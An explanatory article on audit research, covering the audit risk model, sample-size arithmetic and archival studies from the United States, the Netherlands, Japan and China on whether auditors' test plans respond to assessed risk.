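# Evidence that auditors' risk assessments barely change how much they test

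## What auditors are supposed to do with a risk assessment

In a financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether the financial statements present the company fairly under the applicable accounting rules. The opinion offers reasonable assurance, meaning a high level of confidence but not certainty, that the statements contain no material misstatement. A misstatement is a wrong or missing figure or disclosure, whether from error or fraud. It is material if it is important enough to change the judgment of a reasonable person who relies on the accounts.

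Auditors seldom have time to examine every transaction, so they choose which ones to test. The audit team draws up an audit program, which lists the tests it plans to run on the client's accounts. For example, the team might write to a sample of customers to confirm that they owe what the books show, count part of the stock in a warehouse, or compare invoices with shipping records. The team keeps its risk ratings, plans, tests and findings for each client and year in a file called the working papers. Audits usually recur every year, so a team planning this year's tests normally has last year's file.

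Auditing standards require auditors to do more testing, or different testing, where an error is more likely. Researchers who have studied real audit files since 1989 have mostly found that audit programs, the lists of planned tests, change little from year to year and follow the risk ratings only weakly, though some have found a clear response. Whether checking follows risk now also matters for people and AI models that review the work of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as writing and submitting code. Judging whether a response is weak depends on what the standards require and how much the testing should change with risk.

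### What the standards require

In the United States, the rule goes back at least to 1983, when the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the profession's national body, issued *Audit risk and materiality in conducting an audit* (Statement on Auditing Standards No. 47, or SAS 47). Under it, auditors were to weigh risk and materiality together when deciding which tests to do, how many, and when. An amended version survives as *Audit Risk and Materiality in Conducting an Audit*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the audits of companies listed in the United States. Under that version, the greater the risk that an account contains an error, the less risk of missing it the auditor can accept.

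The PCAOB replaced SAS 47 with its own standards for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2010. Its *AS 2301* (2010), which governs testing, tells auditors to "obtain more persuasive audit evidence the higher the auditor's assessment of risk."

Many other countries follow the International Standards on Auditing, issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). ISA 315 covers assessing risk and ISA 330 covers responding to it. ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)*, Singapore's version of ISA 315, says auditors rate risks to determine the nature, timing and extent of their further tests. Auditors of private American companies work under SAS 145, which took effect for periods ending on or after December 15, 2023. It is based on ISA 315, according to the Texas Society of CPAs' *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material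 Misstatement*.

These standards also require a minimum amount of testing that doesn't depend on risk. AS 2301 requires some direct testing of every significant account, however good the client's controls look. ISA 330 currently goes further and requires it for every material balance, class of transactions and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. So auditors have to do some uniform checking, meaning the same review for every item regardless of risk, to comply with the standards.

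In August 2026 the IAASB (2026) published a draft revision of ISA 330, open for comment until December 15. The draft would remove the duty to test every material balance irrespective of risk, according to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB. Auditors would instead have to evaluate at the end of the audit whether their evidence addresses the risks they identified. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standard for the last quarter of 2027.

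Such wording can affect what auditors do. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Lessons learned from the first year of SAS 145*, Tina Nordquist of the North Dakota firm Brady Martz says the firm had been "afraid to reduce testing" in barely material, low-risk areas because of how the earlier standard read. After SAS 145, the firm cut its samples in low-risk areas and moved the time to riskier ones. This is one firm's account of itself, without figures, but it suggests that when testing doesn't vary with risk, the reason is sometimes caution about the rules rather than indifference to risk.

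### The audit risk model

Behind the rule stands a short formula:

**Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement. The PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010) defines the parts of this risk, which correspond to the stages an error must pass through to reach the published accounts.

Inherent risk is the chance that an account contains a material error, leaving aside the client's controls. SAS 47's amended text gives the examples that cash is more likely to be stolen than coal, and that complex calculations go wrong more often than simple ones. Control risk is the chance that the client's controls, such as a second signature on payments, fail to prevent or catch the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss a material error.

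The auditor can only estimate the first two, since they belong to the client. Detection risk is the one the auditor can change. An older American standard on confirmation letters, which the PCAOB keeps in its archive, sets out the order of work: assess inherent and control risk, determine the detection risk that is acceptable, then design an audit program to achieve it. In symbols, the team fixes audit risk at some low level and solves for the rest:

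**Detection risk = audit risk ÷ (inherent risk × control risk)**

Auditors lower detection risk through the nature, extent and timing of their tests, meaning which tests they do, how much they test, and whether they test at or before year-end. A letter from the client's bank is better evidence of the client's balance than what the client says, so asking for the letter instead changes the nature of the test. Drawing 60 invoices instead of 30 changes the extent. Timing matters because new errors can enter the books between a test in October and a December year-end, so a riskier account is a reason to test later or to do more work to cover the gap. AS 2301 also calls for staff whose skill matches the risk, and for closer supervision where risk is higher.

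An audit team can respond to risk without adding hours, which makes its response hard to measure. The Journal of Accountancy's *Why risk assessment merits increased auditor focus* (2020) describes two clients that call for different tests, even though both have a high risk that their allowance for bad debts is wrong. One has poor controls over who gets credit, so the auditor might draw a broad random sample of customers. The other sells to an industry in turmoil, so the auditor might concentrate on customers in that industry and take a smaller random sample of the rest.

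Doing more of an unsuitable test does not help either. The PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*, points out that confirming the debts a client has recorded cannot reveal debts it left out, however many confirmation letters the auditor sends.

### How much should testing change?

The formula gives a rough guide to how much detection risk the team can accept. Suppose the team will accept audit risk of 5%, the figure AS 2315 uses for illustration. If it rates an account's inherent and control risk both at the maximum of 1.0, it can accept detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (1.0 × 1.0), or 5%. If it rates inherent risk at 0.5 and control risk at 0.4, it can accept detection risk of 0.05 ÷ (0.5 × 0.4), or 25%.

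To turn those percentages into work, take a balance of $2 million in money that customers owe. Let the tolerable misstatement, the most error the team can live with in this one account, be $100,000. Assume that the team expects to find no errors and relies on a random sample alone. If exactly $100,000 is wrong, then one dollar in twenty is wrong, and a dollar drawn at random has a 95% chance of being a good one. The chance that *n* draws all miss the error is 0.95 to the power *n*, which is close to e^(−n/20). Setting that equal to the acceptable detection risk gives:

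**Sample size = 20 × (−ln detection risk)**

When the balance is 20 times the tolerable misstatement, the sample size is 60 items at 5% detection risk and 28 at 25%. AS 2315 gives a matching example in its guidance on testing controls: a sample of 60 with no failures can support the conclusion that the true failure rate is not above 5%.

| Inherent risk | Control risk | Acceptable detection risk | Items to test |
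|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 5% | 60 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 10% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% | 32 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 25% | 28 |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 50% | 14 |

The sample should grow with risk, but less than proportionally. Between the 28-item account and the 60-item account, the combined risk rises fivefold and the sample roughly doubles. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of risk adds about 14 items, whatever the starting point. A small change in a rating therefore justifies few extra items. If control risk in the 28-item account goes from 0.4 to 0.5, the sample should grow by about four. So a study that finds a small change in testing has found a weak response only if the change in risk was large. Going from 28 items to 30 would be a weak response if the account had moved from the bottom of the risk scale to the top, but adding three items after a slight increase in one rating would be about what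 the formula prescribes.

A change in assessed risk should change audit hours by a smaller percentage than sample sizes, because much of an audit's time goes on planning, meetings and writing up, and that work does not double when the sample does.

Auditors who do not test whether controls work have less room to vary their work than the full formula suggests. Under SAS 145, they must rate control risk at the maximum, which makes the overall risk rating equal to the inherent risk rating. In the example, halving inherent risk with control risk at the maximum reduces the sample from 60 to 46, or by about a quarter.

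AS 2315 also splits detection risk into two parts, one for analytical procedures (comparing a figure with what the auditor would expect it to be) and one for the detailed sample. If the combined risk doubles and the team adds an analytical procedure with an even chance of catching a material error, the extra procedure offsets the extra risk and the sample can stay the same size. A researcher who counted only sample items would then miss the team's response to the higher risk.

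The arithmetic is a guide, and AS 2315 says that the model does not include every factor that may matter. Few auditors could justify a rating of 0.4 over 0.5, and whether their ratings are accurate enough to act on is a separate question. But a higher assessed risk clearly calls for more testing, and the table gives a fair idea of how much more.

### Across clients and over time

"Testing follows risk" can mean that auditors test riskier clients more, or differently, than safer ones in the same year (a response across clients), or that they change their testing of a client when that client's assessed risk changes (a response over time).

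An audit firm might spend 300 hours every year on a safer client and 500 on a riskier one. A researcher who compares the two in any single year will find that risk and effort go together. The safer client might then install a new accounting system, lose its finance director and get a much higher risk rating. If the team still spends 300 hours and runs the same tests, it has not responded to the change. A researcher can therefore correctly find that the firm does more work for riskier clients and also that it doesn't adjust its work when a client's risk changes.

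The 200-hour gap may not reflect risk, since the second client could just be bigger. Or the team may have thought hard about risk in the first year, set a sensible program, and never revisited it. Risk and audit hours can therefore look strongly correlated across clients even when audit programs are sticky, meaning they stay largely the same when assessed risk changes.

If a client's risks have not changed, its audit program has little reason to change. Even then, under AS 2301, auditors should make some of their testing unpredictable from year to year, partly to address fraud. For example, they might run unannounced tests or test items too small for the usual selection. An exact copy of last year's program would therefore fall short of the standard even if the risk ratings had not changed.

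### Files and experiments

Researchers study what auditors do in two main ways. In an archival study, they examine working papers or firm records from real engagements. In an experiment, they give auditors a written case about a company and ask them to plan the tests. Some participants read that the company's controls are strong, and others read that they are weak. Since nothing else differs between the groups, any difference in their plans comes from the risk information.

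Archival studies can't isolate the cause as cleanly, because riskier clients tend to differ in other ways too and researchers see only what the audit team wrote down. If the form offers only "low," "moderate" and "high," a real change within one band isn't recorded. A team could also choose its tests first and then pick a rating to match, which would look like a response to risk in the records.

Jean Bedard, who surveyed the working papers of actual audits in 1989, noted that auditors in experiments do adjust their plans when the researcher changes the circumstances, but that the adjustment rarely has consequences for them. On a real engagement, somebody has to work any additional hours and somebody has to pay for them. An auditor who cuts a test may have to explain the decision if an error turns up later. Bedard gave two more reasons to expect plans to change less in practice: auditors tend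 to anchor, or stay close to a figure they start from, and the profession has an acronym, SALY, for plans that are the "same as last year." Experiments can show that auditors know which way to adjust their plans when risk rises, but only the working papers of real audits can show whether they do so when the change has consequences.

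## Studies of audit files in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan

The studies of real audit files begin with Bedard's 1989 survey of how and why audit teams revised their plans for substantive tests, which check the figures in the accounts directly rather than the controls behind them. Bedard found that the plans were "quite stable."

When auditors did cut tests, they most often cited strong internal controls or good results in past audits. Both reasons fit the audit risk model, since strong controls lower control risk and a clean record is some evidence that errors are rare. Their reasons for adding tests were more varied. Analytical procedures prompted few of the increases, which is a little surprising because comparing figures with expectations is one of the main ways a team learns that something at the client has changed.

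Perhaps the figures rarely surprised the auditors, but auditors may also notice a surprise and still not change their plan. *Are Audit Programs Responsive to Audit Risk?* (Luo, 2011), a thesis on ten Chinese audit firms, describes an experiment by Glover and colleagues (2000) that showed auditors large, unexpected movements in a company's figures. A high proportion of the auditors were reluctant to change their planned tests.

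The reasons auditors write down are weak evidence about why they changed a plan. They know a partner will read the file, and "strong controls" is what a team would write whether it had studied the controls closely or just wanted to save 20 hours. Two of Bedard's other results don't depend on anyone's explanation. Bedard detected no relationship between the corrections that came out of earlier audits and later revisions to the tests. And changes in the plans had no significant association with inherent risk, according to Luo's summary. ("Significant" here has its statistical meaning: a pattern too strong to put down easily to chance.)

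### Riskier clients, and clients that become riskier

Theodore Mock of the University of Southern California and Arnold Wright of Northeastern University did much of the work that followed. They started with an experiment, reported in *Auditor Evidential Planning Judgments*, on how 21 experienced auditors planned their evidence. They remarked on how little research there was on such judgments. In 1993 they published a study of actual working papers.

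According to Luo, Mock and Wright compared risks with the nature and extent of the planned tests. Some of the risks applied to the whole engagement and others to a particular account. Mock and Wright looked at whether riskier clients got different audit programs from safer ones, and whether a client's program changed when its risks did.

They found no significant link between the level of risk and the nature of the tests. The extent of testing was associated with the level of certain risks, above all the number of errors in prior years. But when a client's risks changed from one year to the next, auditors did not adjust the audit program accordingly.

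Clients with a long history of errors got more testing than clients with a clean history, but there was no detectable increase in testing when a client became riskier from one year to the next. One would expect this pattern if teams considered risk when they first set the level of testing and mostly reused the same program after that.

The weak response of testing to changes in risk ratings could also partly reflect the difficulty of measuring those changes. Most of a client's risk stays the same from year to year, so subtracting one year's rating from the next removes most of the real signal and keeps the noise from both years. Suppose the ratings roughly record what the team believed, 70% of the variation in them between clients is real, and the true risks in consecutive years have a correlation of 0.9. Then only about 19% of the variation in year-to-year rating changes is real. In such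 data, a team that reacted sensibly to what it believed would appear to barely react at all.

That is a reason to be more cautious about the finding on changes than about the finding on levels. But while noise in the risk ratings can hide a response to risk, it can't explain why Bedard found the plans themselves so stable, because it wouldn't make a changed plan look unchanged.

The two studies seem to conflict directly on the role of past errors. In the 1993 study, the number of past errors was the risk most clearly tied to the extent of testing. Bedard, however, found no relationship between earlier adjusting entries (corrections to the client's books) and later revisions to the tests.

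Mock and Wright's link and Bedard's result can both be true, because the link concerns how much testing a client gets and the result concerns whether that testing changes. For example, auditors may have settled long ago on a sample of 60 for a client whose books contain several errors every year, and 30 for a client with fewer errors. A comparison of the two clients would show more testing where there are more errors, but the error-prone client's sample would stay at 60 even if its errors rose from two one year to six the next.

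The studies may also have counted different things. Auditors often find errors that they and the client agree are too small to correct, and these produce no adjusting entry. A team might reasonably plan more work after a year with many small uncorrected errors.

Bedard's result is harder to reconcile with the reasons given in the files Bedard studied, where auditors often cited favorable past results when they cut tests. If a clean record leads to cuts, one would expect some relationship between past corrections and revised plans. There may have been too few revisions for it to show up. Alternatively, many clients may have had clean records, with most of their auditors keeping the tests anyway. Good past results would then be a common reason for cuts but a poor predictor of which teams would make them.

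### Receivables at 74 manufacturers

Mock and Wright (1999), in *Are audit program plans risk-adjusted?*, returned to the question with a broader list of client risks and improved methods. They randomly selected 74 manufacturing clients, 42 in general manufacturing and 32 in high technology. They took the risk assessments and the planned tests for accounts receivable, the money customers owe, from each client's working papers.

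Studying a single account makes the comparison fairer. Auditors test inventory quite differently from a bank balance, so a researcher who pooled the two could mistake differences between accounts for differences in how auditors respond to risk. Receivables suit this kind of study because all manufacturers that sell on credit have them, and auditors have a familiar set of tests for them.

The plans were statistically associated with only a limited number of risks. Mock and Wright cite management aggressiveness, roughly how hard the client's managers push for favorable accounting, as one example. Another is the inherent risk of an existence misstatement, meaning that the books show debts that no customer owes. The plans were associated with both the level of risks and changes in them, so this time auditors showed some response to risk over time as well as across clients.

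Otherwise, audit programs again changed little over time. Auditors also ran many of the same tests across a broad range of engagements, so a safe manufacturer and a risky one could expect much of the same testing. Bedard's survey of revisions did not address this similarity between clients.

Some of that sameness may be compulsory, since auditing standards require a minimum amount of testing for important accounts. The sameness also limits what a researcher can find. If auditors write to customers at 70 of the 74 clients, only an extraordinary pattern among the other four could establish that the decision to send letters depends on risk. The teams might still respond to risk in how many letters they send, or to which customers.

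How researchers measure the nature of testing matters too. Blay, Kizirian and Sneathen (2008), in *Evidential Effort And Risk Assessment In Auditing*, point out that earlier work, including the 1999 study, used specific tests or the number of tests. They preferred to score each procedure by how independent its evidence is of the client's management:

- 3 points for evidence the auditor gets entirely from outside, such as a confirmation sent directly by a bank
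- 2 points for an outside document that has passed through the client's hands, such as a bank statement
- 1 point for something the client prepared, such as its own reconciliation of the bank balance

A team that replaced the client's reconciliation with a letter from the bank would raise its score without changing the number of tests, so a researcher counting tests would record no response to risk.

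Mock and Wright's 1999 results also differ from their 1993 results. According to Luo's summary of the two studies, the extent of testing in 1993 was associated with the level of some risks, but the nature of the tests was not. In 1999, the nature of the tests was associated with changes in some risks, including risks of particular kinds of error within an account. Extent had no significant association with risk that year, and the best predictor of how much a team planned to test was how much it had tested in the prior period.

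So the second study did not simply confirm the links in the first. It found a response in a different place. Practice may have changed in the years between, or the newer study's wider list of risks may have picked up things that the older one missed. Chance is a live possibility too. With 15 risks and 10 features of an audit program there are 150 pairs to check, and at the usual 5% threshold about seven or eight of them would look significant even if auditors ignored risk completely. (Those numbers are only an illustration.)

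There is a reasonable argument that the 1999 links are not flukes. If auditors responded to only two things when planning receivables work, aggressive managers and nonexistent debts would be sensible choices. Managers who want to flatter the accounts can book sales that never happened, and each of those creates a false receivable. Two chance results would probably be harder to explain, although it is easy to find an explanation for a correlation after seeing it.

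Finding no link between risk ratings and the amount of testing across 74 clients is good evidence against a strong link, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. A sample of that size would show a true correlation of 0.5 as significant more than 99% of the time, but a true correlation of 0.2 only about 40% of the time.

Mock and Wright's conclusion is about as strong as their evidence allows. They found no strong relationship between client risks and audit programs, and thought this raised important questions for theory, practice and training. They also reported that plans responded to risk more than earlier research had found, although the response was still limited. Others who cite the study tend to leave out this second finding. Luo's abstract, for example, lists the study among research showing that audit programs "are too static and are not risk adjusted." That is a fair description of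 the program changes over time, but it omits the somewhat greater response to risk than in earlier research.

### Eight Dutch clients

The same list in Luo's abstract includes Quadackers, Mock and Maijoor (1996), a study of Dutch audits, and this citation is more misleading. Luo elsewhere describes the study as reporting "similar static audit programs across time."

A study of eight clients of four Dutch audit firms used documentation from actual audits and follow-up interviews. It found that audit programs differed substantially between clients and, to a lesser extent, over time. The program changed in only two of the eight engagements, and those two clients had the most changes in their risk factors.

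This result can be read either way. Six of the eight programs did not change, but the two that did were for the clients with the most risk changes. There are 28 ways to choose two clients from eight, so a random choice would pick those two less than 4% of the time. That figure should not be given much weight, because eight clients is a tiny sample and the paper could have remarked on many other patterns. Still, the result is evidence against the claim that auditors ignore changes in risk.

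It also suggests that teams may leave the program alone through small changes in risk and revise it when enough has changed at once. That would be a reasonable way to save planning time, since a small change in risk justifies testing few extra items. The American studies were not well placed to detect this pattern. A researcher looking for testing to rise steadily with risk would find only a weak relationship.

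The substantial differences between clients are harder to attribute to risk. The eight clients were spread over four firms, so some of the differences may come from the firms' standard methods. The interviews also revealed influences on the program besides risk, such as a change in the audit team, since a new manager may prefer different tests. Whether a program changes therefore doesn't by itself show whether the auditors took risk into account.

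The Dutch study separated two layers of risk assessment, risk factors and the variables in the audit risk model. Risk factors are facts about the client, such as turnover among its managers or the quality of its internal audit department. The model variables are the inherent and control risk of a given account. The risk factors varied more over time than the model variables did.

An audit team might note in its file that a client lost two senior managers and half its internal auditors in a year, yet still rate the inherent risk of receivables as "moderate," as it did the year before, and plan the same tests. The tests would match the rating, but the rating would not reflect the departures. Comparing only ratings with tests would not reveal this problem. If it explains much of why testing barely changes, pressing auditors to link their tests more closely to their ratings would not help much.

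### A review, and the gap over timing

Bedard, Mock and Wright reviewed the research in 1999. Blay and colleagues summarize the review's conclusions on the three things an auditor can change. Studies had generally not found that the nature of the evidence was related to preliminary risk assessments. There was limited evidence that the extent of testing was related to certain risk factors, and very few studies had looked at timing.

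The lack of evidence on timing weakens the case against auditors. Moving a test from October to year-end is a standard response to higher risk, and it need not change the list of tests or the size of any sample. If audit teams often did this, the early studies would mostly have missed it. Blay and colleagues mention one study that did consider timing, from 1986, but it combined timing and reliance on the client's controls into a single measure, so nobody could tell how auditors had decided on timing alone. Bedard, Mock and Wright found no research that examined the nature, extent and timing of tests together.

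The nature, timing and extent of audit tests can substitute for one another. A team that switches to a stronger test may sensibly do less of it. If the client is riskier, this would look like a good response judged by the nature of the test alone, but like less testing judged by extent alone.

The secondary literature is also not entirely reliable on what the file studies found, and the same few studies can be cited to support either the claim that audit programs are static or the claim that they respond to risk. Blay and colleagues cite Mock and Wright's 1993 paper among those showing that the mix of procedures changes with risk, while Luo reports that the same paper found no significant association between risk levels and the nature of tests. Blay and colleagues also repeat the review's conclusion that the nature of tests is generally unrelated to risk, a few paragraphs after citing four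 papers for the opposite.

Blay and colleagues conclude from Bedard's 1989 survey and the 1999 review that changes in the extent of testing appear to be more common than other changes to the plan. When auditors adjust the plan, they seem more likely to do more or less of the usual tests than to choose new ones. This is the easiest adjustment to make, because the team already has the test written down from last year and only has to change a number.

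### Grouping the risks in Japan

The Japanese evidence is more favorable to auditors. Mock and Wright first studied Japanese audit programs with Hironori Fukukawa in a 2006 paper. The three then published a larger analysis of how auditors allocate their resources. *Client Risk Factors and Audit Resource Allocation Decisions* (Mock, Fukukawa and Wright, 2011) used data from the working papers of 228 clients of one Japanese audit firm.

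The researchers thought earlier studies had gone wrong by examining risks one at a time. Under auditing standards, auditors should consider how risks fit together, and a team that did so would not necessarily react to any single item on the form. They therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings tend to rise and fall together and combines them into a few broad factors. These factors resembled the categories of risk in recent auditing standards. They were significantly related to how the firm allocated its audit resources, including in ways that studies of individual risks had not found.

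Grouping ratings can reveal a link that a single rating may miss. Suppose a client's financial health affects the audit plan and has a correlation of 0.4 with the amount of testing. Suppose also that the form has four ratings, each with a correlation of 0.5 with the client's true financial health, and that their errors are unrelated. Any one rating will then have a correlation of only 0.2 with testing, but the average of the four will have a correlation of about 0.3, because the errors partly cancel. In a sample of 74 clients, that raises the chance of a significant result from about 40% to about 74%.

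A different problem arises when researchers put several closely correlated ratings into one statistical model. The model estimates what each rating contributes while holding the others fixed, but when ratings rarely move separately, the data contain little information about their individual contributions. The results can easily show no significant effect for any single rating even when the ratings clearly matter as a group.

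The Japanese sample was also about three times the size of the 1999 American one. With 228 clients, a study has about an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Some of the apparent improvement between the American and Japanese results could therefore come from greater statistical power rather than a difference in how auditors behaved. If so, the older studies understated how much American auditors were responding to risk.

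Mock and colleagues also added individual risks that earlier studies had not examined. Two of them, how aggressive the client's forecasts were and whether its industry was in decline, were significantly related to resource allocation. Both concern the state of the client's business more than the quality of its bookkeeping. This fits the "holistic" approaches that firms had adopted by then, in which auditors start with the client's business and prospects and then turn to the accounts. If auditors had been responding to industry decline all along, a study that omitted that risk would have shown audit plans varying for no apparent reason.

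None of this does much to refute the charge that auditors copy last year's plan. The Japanese result concerns how firms allocate resources across clients, where the evidence was already more favorable to auditors. Mock and Wright found some response across clients in 1993, and Luo notes that O'Keefe and colleagues (1994) found that clients with higher inherent risk got more hours from junior and senior staff. A firm can send more people to clients in declining industries and still have each team reuse its old program. The relationship is also statistically significant but not necessarily large, since even a fairly weak one will usually be significant in a sample of 228 clients.

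De Martinis, Fukukawa and Mock (2011), in *Exploring the role of country and client type*, compared planned hours and nine risk assessments from working papers at a major audit firm in Australia and another in Japan. The Australian and Japanese auditors differed in the risks they assigned and the total hours they planned, but not detectably in how strongly planned hours responded to risk.

The Australian engagements were in the public sector and the Japanese ones in the private sector, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of country from that of client type, as De Martinis and colleagues acknowledge. This weakens even the finding of no difference, because the two effects could cancel out if Japanese auditors respond more to risk than Australian ones and auditors of public bodies respond more than auditors of companies.

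## Ten Chinese audit firms under risk-based standards

Most of the early file studies drew on large audit firms, mainly American ones. Luo wanted to know whether smaller firms working under newer rules behave the same way. The thesis covers audits by ten Chinese firms outside the Big 4 (the four largest international accounting networks) for fiscal 2007, the first year of new Chinese auditing standards.

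The Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants (CICPA) drafts China's auditing standards and the Ministry of Finance approves them, according to the International Federation of Accountants' guide *Member Organizations*. A World Bank report that Luo cited called the 2007 standards "largely comparable" to the international ones. A later revision achieved full convergence, according to the IAASB's *Chinese Auditing Standards Board and International Auditing and Assurance* (2010). The auditors Luo studied therefore had much the same duty to respond to risk as auditors elsewhere.

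Luo concluded that the firms did not adjust their audit programs to risk, but did set lower thresholds for recording and correcting errors at riskier clients. Luo's estimates support the conclusion about thresholds fairly well. The evidence for the conclusion about testing is weaker, mainly because the estimates don't rule out a sizable effect of risk on audit hours.

### How Luo collected the data

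Luo approached firms in Guangdong, Hebei and Zhejiang through personal contacts and asked each for 15 to 20 high-risk clients and 15 to 20 low-risk ones, chosen at random. Ten firms meeting that request would have supplied at least 300 clients, but they supplied 113. Luo kept only the 104 manufacturers so that accounting differences between industries would not distort the comparison.

For each client, the partner or team head filled in a form from the working papers. They rated risk from 1 to 9 for the client as a whole, for sales and receivables, and for inventory and warehousing. They also gave the hours worked by staff at each rank. For each of the two areas, they listed the five control tests and the five substantive tests that had taken the most time. The firms would not provide data on timing.

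The ratings were the final ones, after the firm had reviewed the file, and may have differed from those the team had when it planned the work. This could distort the results in either direction. A team might have raised its rating after unexpectedly finding problems, which would make its extra work look like a planned response. It might also have lowered its rating after doing a lot of testing and finding nothing, and would then seem to have overtested a safe client.

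One firm tended to rate its clients as riskier overall than the other firms did, so Luo subtracted the gap between that firm's average and the sample average from each of its ratings. Luo made similar corrections for firms that rated harshly or leniently in the two specific areas. The method assumes that the firms' clients were about equally risky on average. If the harsh firm's clients really were riskier, the correction removed a real difference.

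Luo then classified clients rated 3 or below as "lower-risk" and the rest as "higher-risk." The average overall rating was 1.3 in the lower group and 4.8 in the higher one. Since the form labeled 5 as "medium risk," Luo was in effect comparing low-risk clients with medium-risk ones.

### Hours and staff

Luo also divided clients by size, classing them as large if they had more than about 106 million yuan (roughly $14 million) in total assets. The p-value in the table is the chance of seeing a gap at least this big if risk made no difference.

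| | Higher-risk clients | Lower-risk clients | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hours, all clients | 402 | 284 | 0.40 |
| Average hours, large clients | 602 | 584 | 0.94 |
| Average hours, small clients | 73 | 70 | 0.87 |
| Junior share of hours | 55% | 37% | 0.0002 |
| Senior share of hours | 23% | 36% | 0.0002 |

Riskier clients got 118 more hours on average, but the difference almost disappears among clients of similar size. The riskier clients were more often large (23 of 37, compared with 25 of the 60 safer ones).

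That is weaker evidence that the firms ignored risk than it looks, because the firms differed enormously in how long they spent on an audit. The median client at one Zhejiang firm had assets of 184 million yuan and got 34 hours, while the median client at one Guangdong firm was smaller, at 138 million yuan, and got 420 hours. The Zhejiang firms, which worked few hours, also gave higher risk ratings on average (3.5, against 2.2 in Guangdong), so a simple comparison of riskier and safer clients would tend to hide any response to risk within each firm.

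Luo's regression compares clients of the same firm and adjusts for client size, whether the client had publicly traded securities, and how far the team relied on the client's controls. Among the 69 clients with complete data, Luo reports no significant increase in total hours at riskier clients (p = 0.17).

Still, Luo's model estimates that a higher rating raises hours by roughly 30% for the median client, which has 103 million yuan in assets. The effect on the logarithm of hours is 0.014 times the logarithm of the client's assets, which for this client is 0.014 × 18.45, or about 0.26. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% fewer hours to almost 90% more.

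A 30% increase in hours would be a reasonable response, because hours should rise much less than risk does. So Luo's data can't distinguish firms that ignored risk from firms that responded about as much as they should have.

The regression also gives a different result for staffing. Junior staff, with up to two years' experience, worked significantly more hours at riskier clients. For the median client, the same calculation gives about 80% more junior hours and almost no change in senior hours. It appears that the firms added junior time at riskier clients while keeping senior time about the same.

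Even so, this differs from China's guidance on responding to risk, CICPA's *中国注册会计师审计准则第 1231 号* (2023), which suggests assigning more experienced staff or using experts when the risk to the financial statements as a whole is higher. Bell, Doogar and Solomon (2008), by contrast, found that hours at every rank rose with the client's business risk.

Luo suggests that the firms were adding routine, repetitive work. That could be sensible for some risks. If a team decides to write to 60 customers instead of 30, a junior can send the extra letters. But more routine work would be a poor way to check whether managers have underestimated their bad debts, because judging an estimate takes experience.

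Many of these audits were also short, so teams may have had little time left to vary their work after doing the tests that every audit needs. The median audit took 80 hours, or one week for two people. Teams spent about 39% of their time on sales and receivables, compared with 15% on receivables in Mock and Wright's 1999 sample.

### Which tests, and how much of each

Luo measured the nature of testing partly by counting the main tests each team listed. For sales and receivables, teams listed slightly fewer substantive tests at riskier clients (an average of 4.0, against 4.4). This measure can't reveal much, because the form had room for only five tests. A team that ran twelve would get the same score as one that ran five.

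Luo's comparison of test types is more informative. It sorts the listed tests into ten types, such as questioning the client's staff, inspecting documents and confirming balances with outsiders. In sales and receivables, teams with riskier clients relied less on questioning staff (4% of the listed control tests, compared with 9% for teams with less risky clients) and more on watching the client's controls in operation (22%, compared with 14%). They also relied more on reworking transactions or tracing them to supporting documents, known as reprocessing and vouching (16% of substantive tests, compared with 8%).

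Those shifts mostly go toward stronger evidence, but each had a p-value between 0.07 and 0.09. Luo made 20 such comparisons across the two areas, so about two would fall below 0.10 by chance. No inventory comparison fell below 0.10. Confirmations, which are stronger evidence still, made up a smaller share of the substantive tests for riskier receivables (29%, against 38%), although this gap could easily be chance too. These results support Luo's finding of no clear change in the types of test.

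Luo measured the extent of testing as the hours spent on the listed tests divided by the total hours for the audit. This ratio would not change if a team doubled all of its work, but it can show whether the team moved effort toward a risky part of the accounts. On average, Luo found no such movement.

The average conceals two opposite patterns, however:

| Share of total audit hours | Large clients, higher risk | Large clients, lower risk | Small clients, higher risk | Small clients, lower risk |
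|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tests, sales and receivables | 12.5% | 7.3% | 8.2% | 16.7% |
| Control tests, inventory | 6.4% | 3.8% | 6.0% | 10.6% |
| Substantive tests, inventory | 17.1% | 9.0% | 11.5% | 18.9% |

At large clients, teams gave risky inventory nearly twice the share of substantive testing that they gave safe inventory, but at small clients they gave risky inventory a smaller share than safe inventory. The effect of risk differs significantly between large and small clients in all three rows (p = 0.0003 for substantive inventory tests). It did not differ significantly in the fourth comparison, substantive tests of sales and receivables.

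Luo treats these figures mainly as a finding about client size. They also show that auditors directed effort toward the risk at large clients, so "no adjustment" is a bad description of those audits. The reverse pattern at small clients is harder to explain. Unlike the regression, this analysis doesn't allow for differences between audit firms, so the small, risky clients may have been audited by firms that divided their hours differently. That possibility also weakens the encouraging result for large clients.

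### What the firms did with errors

Luo recorded two cutoffs for each audit. Materiality is the size above which auditors will require the client to correct an error. The posting threshold is a smaller amount above which they write an error down, so that they can later check whether small errors add up to a large one.

Both cutoffs were lower at riskier clients. Materiality averaged 0.27% of the client's total assets, compared with 0.45% at safer clients. The posting threshold averaged 0.07%, compared with 0.32%. At a client with 100 million yuan in assets, an auditor using these averages would record errors above 70,000 yuan if the client were riskier and above 320,000 yuan if it were safer.

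The riskier group contained more large clients, which also tended to have lower cutoffs relative to their assets. When Luo accounted for size, the difference in materiality remained significant (p = 0.015) but the difference in posting thresholds became borderline (p = 0.084), so the materiality result is more reliable.

Stricter cutoffs did not always lead to corrected accounts. On average, riskier clients accepted 80% of the errors found, by value, and safer clients accepted 97%. Luo sees this reluctance as a good reason for auditors to set stricter cutoffs, but it also means that auditors gained less from them than the percentages suggest.

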